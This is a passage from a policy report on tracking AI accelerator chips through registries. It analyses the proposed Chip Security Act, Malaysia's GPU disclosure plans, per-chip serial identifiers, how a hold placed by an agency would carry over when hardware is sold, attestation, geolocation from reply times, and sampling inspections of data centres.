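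Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026, would keep this record-keeping power but let Commerce demand information from many more people. They include anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution of a chip that is going abroad or changing hands there. This probably covers dealers, and it may cover the operator of the building that houses the chips, who is likely to know when servers leave. Breaking the new rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of commercial technology with military uses.

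The record would cover individual chips and servers. The amendment's definition of a covered product does not include network switches or ordinary processors, so Commerce could list every accelerator in the Owner's cluster without recording the network that connects them into a cluster.

The amendment also doesn't require the record to name a chip's owner. Commerce may verify ownership and location, but the fields specified for the record are location and current end-user. Commerce could still add the owner's name. Recording the end-user is sensible for catching smugglers, because what matters there is who ends up using the chips. It is less suitable for a hold, because the owner is the one who can sell them.

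If Buyer A bought 64 servers in Frankfurt and kept them running for the same customer, neither of the required fields would change. Commerce could still ask who owned the servers, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

Under the amendment's rules of interpretation, the section does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips located in the United States. Nor does it direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a "kill switch" (a way of disabling the chip remotely) or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. These rules do not forbid Commerce from imposing such requirements. But the power to demand information covers only chips that are going abroad or changing hands there, so if both the Owner and Buyer A were in Ohio, Commerce could not use it to learn of their sale.

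Buyers would be unlikely to see the record. The amendment applies the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act, which protects information obtained through reporting requirements and enforcement activity unless the Secretary decides that its release is in the national interest. An entry about a pending case would come from enforcement activity. The Secretary could presumably make an exception, as BIS did when it published its list of aircraft in Russia, but a buyer could not require one.

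The record power is also optional and has no deadline, but Commerce would have to issue a final rule within a year of enactment requiring a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism need not be built into the chip. Regular on-site inventories, statements by a trusted company that it still has all of its chips, or location checks over a network would count. The rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

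In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act looked likely to become law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it and two other measures on chip exports in the final defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the three had undergone "minimal changes". She describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which fits the June amendment.

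The negotiators reconciling the House and Senate bills had not released the final text, so the record power could still differ from Huizenga's version. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with that of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had taken a first procedural step on 3 December towards a combined bill that might include the defence act. Thune said the text might come out that weekend. Both chambers still had to vote, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

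The Act's supporters seem more interested in recording which country chips go to than who owns them. Senator Elizabeth Warren said, in remarks Eastland quotes, that chips leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag could show that Buyer B's 32 servers had arrived in Malaysia, but not that the Owner had been under a hold when it sold them.

### Malaysia's disclosure plans

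Malaysia has the opposite problem from the United States, since the chips are on its territory but it does not know who brought them in. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government would require data centres by law to declare their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. He later said the requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The ministry also wants information on data centres' customers, especially Chinese ones, as it prepares for the US remote-access rule.

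The Digital Ministry is separately drafting a data centre bill, which it expects to bring to parliament in 2027. It is not clear how much of the disclosure plan that bill will contain.

The number of imported GPUs is a total of past imports, so it does not change when GPUs are resold within the country. Suppose the Owner's hall were in Malaysia and its operator had declared 1,024 imported accelerators. If the Owner sold 512 of them to another Malaysian company, the total would still be 1,024. The hall's electricity use at full load would fall by about 0.65 megawatts if the buyer took away its half of the servers, but would not change if the buyer left them running there.

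Because the Malaysian record covers only US-controlled chips, it could omit chips from other countries' manufacturers, and a change in American export rules could add chips to it or remove them. The limit makes sense for a government that wants to show Washington that it is enforcing American restrictions, but a Malaysian regulator with a domestic case against a data centre would probably want a record of all the centre's AI chips.

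The duty would also fall on data centres, which may not have the information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that operators who only provide the building may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that most have confidentiality agreements with their customers. They may also know little about who owns the machines if their tenant leases its servers from someone else.

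On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that he asked parliament how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, officials wanted the information so they could create records in "the public registry" and watch for chips shipped on to other countries. The newspaper does not say what this registry is, who can search it or whether it would list individual chips.

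The US government may not have a good list of AI chip holders to give Malaysia. CNAS complained in 2023 that BIS lacked one, and the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia will mainly produce names for future shipments. Nvidia and the server makers know their own customers, but a customer may be a dealer. Any list Malaysia did get would show the first buyers, and officials would still have to find out who has the chips now.

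### What the schemes would record

In the table below, a domestic sale is one inside the country whose government keeps the record or, for an international scheme, inside any participating country. "Not proposed" means the published design does not offer buyers access.

| Scheme | Objects or totals | Domestic sales | Open to buyers | Field for pending enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS registry | Individual exported chips | No | Not proposed | No |
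| Grunewald and Fist notices | Transfers of controlled chips abroad | No | Not proposed | No |
| Scher and Thiergart registry | Chips, with owner and location | Yes | Not proposed | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, supply registry | Production totals and makers' sales | First sales only | Not proposed | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, chain of custody | Individual chips | Yes | Not proposed | No, but its keeper could issue flags |
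| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Total computing power of each cluster | Only above the threshold | No | No |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Individual chips abroad | No | No | No |
| Malaysia's planned disclosures | Number of imported GPUs | No | Unclear | No |

None of these schemes has a field for recording a pending enforcement case. The two that would track individual chips through domestic sales both depend on an international agreement that does not exist. The Chip Security Act is the most likely to take effect soon, but its record would not include the American servers in the example.

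If one of these records were open to buyers, a careful buyer could see that a thief selling the Owner's servers was not their registered owner. But when the Owner itself sells 64 servers on day 10, Buyer A would find the Owner correctly listed. If the record didn't show the hold, the search might even reassure Buyer A that the sale was safe.

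## How a registry could identify chips and clusters

A buyer can find a hold in a registry only by searching for something the buyer already knows, such as the seller's name, the building's address or a number on the machine. The registry's designers must therefore decide whether each entry covers a chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack, a cluster or a site. Most published proposals would register individual chips, but dealers sell servers, and an agency may want to place a hold on a cluster.

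### Numbers on current hardware

In an H100 server, each AI chip sits on its own small board, called a module, and eight modules plug into a larger baseboard. Technicians replace the chip and its module together, so a registry can treat them as one object.

NVIDIA's manual for its management software describes two main identifiers for an accelerator. The serial number matches the one printed on the board. The UUID, or universally unique identifier, can be read by software but does not appear on any label. NVIDIA describes both as globally unique and unchangeable, but the manual also notes that several accelerators on one board may share a serial number. A registry should therefore store both.

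Someone inspecting a switched-off server in a warehouse can rely only on the labels. On a running server, a single command lists the serial numbers, according to an NVIDIA guide (2023). Some servers also provide them through a management controller, a small separate computer for managing the machine remotely. A script could probably collect all 1,024 numbers in the example within hours, if the Owner let the agency run it.

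The baseboard and the server also have their own serial numbers, as does the rack in Nvidia's newer systems. In those systems, a compute tray holds four accelerators, and Nvidia's *Appendix B* describes clusters built from racks of 18 trays. A sample listing in Lenovo's *GPU problems*, from March 2026, shows an accelerator with the serial number 1652725032738 in slot 26 of a rack with the serial number 1822725187334. If someone moved the accelerator's tray to another rack, the listing should show the new rack's serial number and the same accelerator number. Nvidia's rack switches also have serial numbers and show their positions in the same way.

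| Unit | Existing identifier | After a repair | After a sale in lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and module | Serial number and UUID | A replacement has new numbers | Unchanged |
| Baseboard | Serial number | A replacement has a new number | Unchanged |
| Server | Serial number | A technician can re-enter the old number | Unchanged if the server stays whole |
| Rack | Serial number | Unchanged if the frame stays | Trays may end up in other racks |
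| Cluster | None from the manufacturer | Its parts list changes | No obvious successor |
| Site | Address | Unchanged | Wrong for any machine that moves |

### Why the accelerator is the safest basic unit

Registering only servers would leave a gap, though it would be simpler, with 128 entries in the example instead of 1,024. The Owner could move accelerators from listed servers into unlisted ones and sell those, and a buyer who searched for an unlisted server's number would find nothing. Accelerators are easy to remove. In Dell's instructions for an H100 server, the technician undoes four screws and lifts out the accelerator with its heat sink.

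A server's identity also depends partly on a serial number that technicians can enter themselves. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR680a V3 Hardware Maintenance Guide* (2025), which covers a server for Nvidia's B200 accelerators, explains how to replace the accelerators, baseboard, system board and chassis. After fitting a new system board, the technician must re-enter the server's serial number, and the guide gives a command for doing so. This lets the server keep its identity after an ordinary repair, but a dishonest owner might use the same command to enter another server's number.

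Servers still need their own entries because dealers advertise and price them as servers. If a server's number is wrong, its accelerators' numbers provide a second way to find a hold.

In the design covered by Lenovo's *Remove GB200-NVL4 board*, technicians remove a board with four accelerators as one unit, so a single fault could take four registered numbers out of service. According to Nvidia's service manual for its GB200 racks (NVIDIA, 2025), customers can replace power supplies, their management modules and cache drives, but must contact Nvidia about other parts. Nvidia then issues a return number and supplies the replacement, so its records could help a registry check an owner's claim that a part had failed.

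### How fast a parts list ages

The best-known figures on failures come from Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, which is dated but involved the same chip as the example. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, GPU memory 72, and two smaller categories of GPU fault 36. These total 256, or one for every 64 GPUs.

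At the same rate, the Owner's 1,024 accelerators would have 16 such failures in 54 days and about 108 in a year:

1,024 × (256 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 108

If each failure led to the replacement of a different accelerator, a list made on day 0 would have about six outdated numbers by day 20 and more than a hundred after a year. If a year's replacements were spread at random, they would affect more than half of the 128 servers. An entry should therefore still apply to a server after one of its eight accelerators is replaced.

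These figures are an upper bound on replacements when technicians change accelerators individually, because many failures need no new part. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73%. If those shares applied to the Owner's 108 failures, between about 29 and 84 would need more than a restart, and a reset would fix some of those. The shares cover failures in general, so they may not fit GPU faults exactly.

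Newer data show a different mix of faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which memory faults caused 155 interruptions and faulty computing circuits caused 50. *Leto* explains that some memory errors stop a program but leave the accelerator usable, so this mix may mean fewer replacements per failure. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates applied to whole servers, the Owner would have three to six failed servers a month.

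### Why a cluster has no lasting identity

Gradual replacement is manageable if someone updates the list, but splitting a cluster is harder to handle. If the Owner sells 64 of its 128 servers, either half could equally be considered the original cluster. If the Owner then buys 64 new servers and connects them to the ones it kept, it again has 1,024 accelerators in the same hall, but half of the machines under investigation are elsewhere.

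A registry could list the machines that made up the Owner's cluster at a stated time. An agency could then hold "the 128 servers and 1,024 accelerators listed on day 5", and that description would still be clear after a later sale. If the registry listed "the Owner's cluster" as a single object, it would be unclear where that object was on day 20.

If the agency also wants the machines to keep working together, the list should include the network. The reference design has 48 switches, and the Owner could sell them and keep every server, which would stop the cluster from working as one computer.

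### Five ways to search

Five indexes would be useful in a registry of AI chips, so that users could search the same records by holder name, serial number, site, enforcement case number or beneficial owner. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls the holder.

| Index | What a buyer could learn | What a lender could learn | What an agency could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
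| Holder's name | Whether a case names the seller | Which machines the borrower holds | Which machines a suspect holds |
| Beneficial owner | Whether the seller's group is under investigation | Who controls the borrower | Which related companies hold other machines |
| Serial number | Whether a hold covers this machine | Whether the borrower still has the collateral | Who holds this machine now |
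| Site | Whether holds cover machines in this building | Where the collateral is | Which machines are there and who owns them |
| Case number | What the hold forbids and when it ends | Whether the case affects its collateral | Which machines are still under the hold |

The serial-number index matters most to a buyer and reveals the least. A name search could show how many accelerators a competitor has, but a serial-number search is useful only to someone who already has the number. A registry could open the serial-number and case-number indexes to everyone and limit the others to agencies and to lenders that have the borrower's consent.

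Technicians already prefer serial numbers. Dell notes in *PowerEdge*, a support article on finding failed accelerators, that serial numbers are easier to search for than UUIDs. A registry covering several manufacturers would also need to record the maker and model, as the aircraft registry does, because two companies could use the same serial number.

A serial-number search works only if the buyer has the numbers before paying. Buyer A would need 64 server numbers and 512 accelerator numbers, so it should ask for a list before it sends a deposit. A dishonest seller could supply numbers from other machines, so the buyer would have to compare the list with the hardware, perhaps using cryptographic keys inside the chips.

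### A parent-and-child record

The following design would use the identifiers above to connect a hold on a cluster to the cluster's parts. It was devised for this report, and nobody seems to have published it as a proposal for AI chips.

The cluster has a "parent" entry. Each server is its "child", and each accelerator is a child of its server. Every entry gives the object's own numbers and its holder, and every link between two entries has a start date and, once the part leaves, an end date. Four rules govern a hold:

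1. When an agency enters a hold on a parent, the registry copies it to every part listed under that parent, along with the case number and the time.
2. A part keeps its copy after it leaves the parent, whoever holds it.
3. A replacement part receives the hold, and the part it replaces keeps the hold until the agency releases it.
4. When the agency ends the hold, the registry removes every copy with that case number and leaves other holds in place.

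Copying the hold is safer than recording it only on the cluster and relying on the links. If the Owner sold a server, someone would record that it had left the cluster, and a search for the server would then no longer lead to the cluster's entry or the hold.

The third rule stops the Owner from reporting working accelerators as broken, replacing them with cheap ones and selling the originals. Its drawback is that a manufacturer would receive broken parts that were still under a hold, but the agency could release each part as soon as the manufacturer confirmed its return. The agency could also use the failure figures as a rough check. At the Llama 3 rate, an owner with 1,024 accelerators would expect at most about nine GPU failures a month, so a report of 100 would justify an inspection.

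Ansari describes registries that follow a chip from fabrication to destruction. Under this design, a destroyed chip's entry would stay in the registry with an end date, so that nobody could reuse its number for another chip.

Suppose the agency in the example enters its hold on the cluster on day 5. The registry copies the hold to 128 servers and 1,024 accelerators, so 1,153 entries are under the hold, including the cluster's own. On day 8 a technician replaces a broken accelerator in a server that the Owner will keep. The new accelerator receives the hold and the broken one keeps it, so 1,154 entries are now under it.

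After the sale on day 10, all 576 entries for Buyer A's servers and accelerators still show the hold. After the resale on day 20, the 288 entries for Buyer B's servers and accelerators also show it. If Buyer B takes one accelerator out of its server and offers it to someone else, that person can still find the hold. Whether the hold binds any of these buyers depends on the law behind the registry.

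### What the two buyers find

Suppose the agency had used only one index on day 5, and each buyer searched using details from its own purchase. Buyer A would search for the Owner's name, the address of the Owner's hall or the servers' serial numbers. Buyer B would search for Buyer A's name, the place where Buyer B inspected the servers or the same serial numbers.

| Index used for the hold | Buyer A, day 10 | Buyer B, day 20, if Buyer A moved the servers | Buyer B, day 20, if the servers stayed in the Owner's hall |
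|---|---|---|---|
| The Owner's name | Finds the hold | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| The Owner's site | Finds the hold | Finds nothing | Finds the hold |
| Serial numbers | Finds the hold | Finds the hold | Finds the hold |

The site index is better than the name index when servers change hands without moving, because the building's address does not depend on who sells them. But commercial data centres have many tenants, so a buyer who searched for the address might find a hold on somebody else's machines. The buyer would then need serial numbers to check whether the hold covered the servers for sale. A cautious buyer might abandon the purchase instead, which would be unfair to an innocent seller.

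The site index could still serve as a backup during the agency's first few days. On day 0 the agency probably knows the hall's address but may not have a list of the machines. It could enter a short hold on the Owner's machines at that address and replace it with a hold listing serial numbers once it had an inventory.

### Sales of companies

Someone can gain control of a cluster by buying the company that owns it. If the Owner's shareholders sell the whole company to Buyer A on day 10, the company still owns all 128 servers. The serial numbers, the site and the holder's name stay the same, so a registry that records only transfers of chips would not record the sale.

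A change of shareholders does little harm to many holds. An injunction against the Owner still applies, and the new shareholders cannot sell the servers through the company any more freely than the old ones could. The change matters more if the agency is concerned about who controls the machines, as CFIUS was when it acted against the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems. For such cases, owners would have to report changes in their beneficial owners as well as sales of hardware.

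A two-step sale is more likely to mislead a buyer. The Owner could transfer 64 servers to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. A search under the subsidiary's name would find no case against it, but a search by the servers' numbers would still find the hold. The beneficial-owner index would also show the subsidiary's link to the Owner if the buyer searched before the subsidiary was sold.

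### Leases and rented computing time

A lease separates ownership of a machine from its use, so a registry needs separate fields for the owner, the lessee and the operator of the site. If the Owner leased 64 servers to Buyer A for three years and Buyer A took them away, the cluster would be split even though no ownership had changed. In a sale and leaseback, ownership changes but the cluster stays together. For example, the Owner could sell all 128 servers to a finance company and rent them back the same day. A registry that recorded only the end-user and the location would not show this sale.

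A hold on leased machines can also affect an owner that did nothing wrong. Suppose a finance company owns the cluster and the company under investigation leases it. When the lease ends, the finance company will want to lease the servers to someone else, but every registry entry will still show the hold. If the agency only wanted to stop the first lessee from using the machines, it could record that purpose and end the hold when the lessee gave them up.

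A hardware registry is poorly suited to tracking rented computing time. A cloud customer may use an accelerator for an hour and never learn its serial number. If a cluster's 1,024 accelerators each had a new customer every hour, the registry would receive 24,576 changes a day, none of which would affect who could sell the machines. An agency that wants to stop a particular use would do better to send its order to the cloud company.

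A customer that reserves a whole cluster for two years is in much the same practical position as a lessee, and a hold could deprive it of computing power it had planned to use. A registry could record rentals above a set size and length, though a customer might then split its contract to stay below the limits.

### Chips made before registration began

Many accelerators were in use before anyone could have registered them. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators already have serial numbers and UUIDs, so owners could send in lists without altering the hardware, whereas railway vehicles needed new plates with new numbers. Some owners would not send in lists, so a buyer who found no entry for a chip could not tell whether it was free of holds or missing from the registry.

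A registry of holds can be useful before it has a complete record of owners. When an agency places a hold on an unregistered server, it could also create entries for the server and its accelerators, listed by their identifying numbers. A buyer who searched for those numbers would find the hold, even if nobody had registered any other machine in the building. The agency would still have to get the numbers from the owner, the manufacturer's sales records or an inspection. A complete ownership register would mainly save the agency time at the start of a hold.

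A thief or smuggler might also register an older chip before its real owner does. A first entry should therefore count only as a claim, like an entry in the aircraft registry. Manufacturers' records could help settle some disputes, but they usually identify only the first buyer, and an honest fourth owner may have trouble documenting the sales in between.

Consumer graphics cards would be harder to include. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one user looked through published listings and found that GeForce cards, sold mainly for gaming, always showed "N/A" instead of a serial number. These cards may still have a UUID, but a buyer would have to install the card and turn on the computer to read it.

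## How registry entries could be checked

An entry in a chip registry contains several claims. If an entry lists accelerator number 417 as held by the Owner in the Owner's hall, it implies that accelerator 417 exists, that the machine in the hall is that accelerator and not a similar one, that it is there now, and that it belongs to the Owner. Each claim can be false while the others are true. In the Super Micro case, if prosecutors are right, the listed servers existed, but the objects set out for the auditors were replicas.

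Technical checks can support a registry entry's claims about a chip's existence, identity and location. But signing a contract of sale changes nothing in the chip, so the claim about ownership has to rest on documents.

### Comparing reports

Bookkeeping is the cheapest check. The seller and the buyer each report a sale, and the registry compares the two reports. For any holder, the numbers should satisfy:

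closing stock = opening stock + purchases − sales − machines scrapped

After the sale on day 10, the Owner should have 128 + 0 − 64 − 0 = 64 servers. If the Owner reports the sale but Buyer A does not, the registry has no recorded holder for the 64 servers sold and can ask Buyer A about them. If neither company reports the sale, the records still add up, with all 128 servers listed under the Owner, and only a check of the machines could show that half of them are gone.

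Comparing registry entries with factory shipments shows how many chips are missing from the registry. If a chipmaker has shipped a million accelerators of one type and the registry has entries for 900,000, 100,000 are unregistered. Finding out who has them is harder. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tracing a chip through such a chain would require every company in it to report its sale.

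Customs records can expose a false description of a shipment. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and the price was $264,108 each. That is too much for a chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. At that price, the $11 million shipment held about 42 units. Such a mismatch is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove what was in the boxes.

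The same report describes how reporters used a serial number to trace a rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at a Shanghai data centre to its manufacturer. A company had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filing gave the serial number. A public warranty database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, along with a model name that matched a GB300 rack. Gigabyte would not tell the reporters who had bought the rack, but a registry of transfers could have identified the buyer. Another company had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site without serial numbers, which made them harder to trace.

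However, the borrower supplied the number in the filing. The number is good evidence that Gigabyte made such a rack, but weaker evidence that the rack was in Shanghai.

### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographic proof by which a chip shows that it is a particular genuine device. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, its private key, and keeps a record of a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A typical check has four steps:

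1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs that number together with measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier checks the signature, using certificates that lead back to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer expects.

The random number stops an old answer from passing as a new one. Nvidia says that in its system, a remote service run by the company does the comparison and returns a pass or a fail.

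A registry could use attestation if the manufacturer told it which public key belongs to which serial number. A valid signature would then show that the accelerator with that number was switched on and responding. This is much better evidence than a sticker, because a replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature.

The proof is only as reliable as the protection of the key. Scher and Thiergart find it unclear how well the key in an H100 is protected, and they suspect that existing chips would not withstand attacks by the most capable governments, which might spend billions of dollars to evade a treaty. The Owner in the example is a company trying to sell some servers, so attestation might be adequate for a hold well before it is for a treaty.

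Attestation has two practical limits for used hardware. A chip can attest only while it is running, so a dealer with boxed servers in a warehouse would have to unpack them and switch them on. The H100 has a key, but Nvidia's monitoring service offers attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an agency could not use it to attest the 1,024 accelerators in the example.

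A missing response is also hard to interpret. The accelerator may have failed, or a technician may have unplugged it temporarily. The registry would need to allow some time for repairs before treating the chip as missing.

### Location from reply times

A signed answer can also show roughly where a chip is. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and no reply can arrive faster than that. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and times the answer, then:

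maximum distance = (200 km per millisecond × reply time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the server, and a reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000. The chip is usually closer than this limit, since cables do not run straight and the network equipment and the signing take time. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

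A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may be caused by either distance or a busy network. The law has to allow for this ambiguity. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair a check before they must report that it has failed.

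Suppose the Owner's hall is in Ohio and Buyer B moves its 32 servers to Malaysia, about 15,000 kilometres away. Replies to a timing server in Ohio, which used to arrive within a millisecond, would now take at least 150 milliseconds, so the move would be obvious. If Buyer A moved its 64 servers to another hall only 30 kilometres away, replies might still arrive within a millisecond. Reply times are therefore better for checking which continent a server is on than which building it is in, and near a border they may not even be enough to identify the country. For example, a 100-kilometre circle around a server in Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

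Timing locates whatever holds the private key, so it has the same weakness as attestation. Scher and Thiergart call the timing technically straightforward and regard the security of the key as the main problem. In 2024 they thought chips with secure location checks were at least two years away. As a faster alternative, they suggested putting a separate secure processor next to an existing chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. They estimated that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installation would require physical access to every chip, which is a serious obstacle for the world's whole stock but a smaller one for a single cluster under a court order.

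### Inspecting a sample

An inspector in the hall can settle much of this by looking. Checking all 1,024 accelerators individually takes time, but a random sample is often enough. The formula behind the CNAS inspection plan works here too. If a fraction f of the listed accelerators is missing, the probability that n random checks find at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the 1,024 accelerators are missing, which is about 51, then 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. (The formula is slightly pessimistic, because it allows for checking the same accelerator twice. If the inspector avoids repeats, about 57 checks are enough.)

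| Share missing | Accelerators missing | Checks for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 5 |
| 10% | About 102 | 29 |
| 5% | About 51 | 59 |
| 1% | About 10 | 299 |

If Buyer A had removed its 64 servers, five checks would probably reveal it, even if the inspector had not noticed the empty racks. Small removals are much harder to find. The inspector would have to check 973 of the 1,024 accelerators to have a 95% chance of noticing that one was missing. A clean sample also leaves some doubt, since a hall with 5% of its accelerators missing would pass a 59-check inspection about one time in twenty.

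The inspector has to draw the sample from the registry's list, because a sample drawn from the machines in the hall could never include one that had been removed.

Spreading the checks across more servers also makes the inspector more likely to find a missing one. Suppose six servers, containing 48 accelerators, are missing. An inspector who picks eight servers from the list and checks all 64 of their accelerators has only about a one-in-three chance of picking a missing server. Checking one accelerator in each of 59 different servers raises the chance to about 98%, with slightly fewer checks.

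The inspector should identify each accelerator by reading the serial number from the running machine, not the label, or by obtaining a signed attestation from newer chips. Inspection and attestation work well together because the signature identifies the chip and the inspector can see that it is in the right hall.

### Why visits should be unannounced

The sampling formula assumes that the same fraction of chips is missing on the day of the visit as on any other day. An owner who knows the date can have every registered chip in place for that day, and then no sample of any size will reveal that chips are missing at other times.

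Rehman criticises the committee's version of the Chip Security Act on this ground. That version would accept, among other measures, "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman admits having no legal background, but the objection depends more on arithmetic than on law. A rule could keep scheduled visits for routine matters and add unannounced ones, as nuclear inspectors do.

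Random visits still leave gaps. If inspectors have a one-in-thirty chance of visiting on any day, the chance of at least one visit in the ten days between the sale to Buyer A and the resale to Buyer B is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or about 29%. An agency that already has a case against the Owner would do better to visit at once, record what is there, and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and perimeter controls where visits are too rare to catch chips leaving. For a hold that lasts a few weeks, a camera on the loading dock may be more useful than repeated counts.

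Seals on the racks could also help. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. A seal cannot recover a removed server, but it alerts the agency on the day it is broken, so the agency can investigate before the next inspection.

All of this requires a right to enter. A court order or a licence condition can provide that right in the United States, but an American agency working abroad generally needs the local government's cooperation.

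### Evidence of ownership

| Method | Does the chip exist? | Is it this chip? | Is it here? | Does this party own it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reports | Supports the claim | Only if the reports list serial numbers | Only as reported | Shows that both parties tell the same story |
| Attestation | Yes, if it is running | Yes, if the key is secure | No | No |
| Signed reply, timed | Yes, if it is running | Yes, if the key is secure | Within a radius | No |
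| Inspection | Yes | Yes, with an electronic reading | Yes, that day | No |

If Buyer A leaves its 64 servers in the Owner's racks, none of the technical checks will reveal the sale. The evidence is a contract, an invoice and a bank payment, and perhaps a new insurance policy and a release from the lender.

Registry staff could compare these documents with each other and ask both parties to confirm them. Bank records are especially useful for checking dates. If the Owner produces a contract on day 12 for the sale of the servers, dated day 3, before the agency had its hold, a payment made on day 11 would be a reason to doubt that date.

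The registry could also give each owner a cryptographic key and require it to sign every transfer with that key. The signature would show who approved a transfer and stop strangers from filing false ones. But a thief or a dismissed employee might have the key, and a company's former directors might still have it after a court appoints a receiver. A court would decide who owned the servers based on the contract and the law, and would treat the signature as one piece of evidence.

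### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working check on AI chips at scale is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a maintenance product announced in December 2025 and generally available since 11 May 2026. It lets operators monitor, among other things, power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory errors, the state of the connections between chips, and whether all machines have the same drivers and firmware (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia but cannot change anything on the server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on demand.

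The software estimates a chip's location from its readings and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in government audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how precise the result will be.

The software was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. In autumn 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies in South-East Asia that they had to sign up for the software to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to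 use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers some of these companies, without saying which. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

Nvidia gave no starting date for the duty, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia could presumably refuse to supply a company that did not comply, but that threat would have little effect on someone who buys used H100s from a dealer and needs nothing more from Nvidia.

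Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the software probably covers about 1% of that computing power, even if most of the enrolled chips are newer and faster than an H100. The new duty should raise that share, but only to the extent that holders enrol their chips.

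The customer sees the readings for its own machines, and Nvidia's cloud service receives them. It is less clear how much Nvidia knows about where the chips are. Jacobs wrote that the company could see chips that appeared in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Under the November plan, customers will use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia has not announced any access for prospective buyers, so Buyer A could not use the software to look up the 64 servers it was about to pay for.

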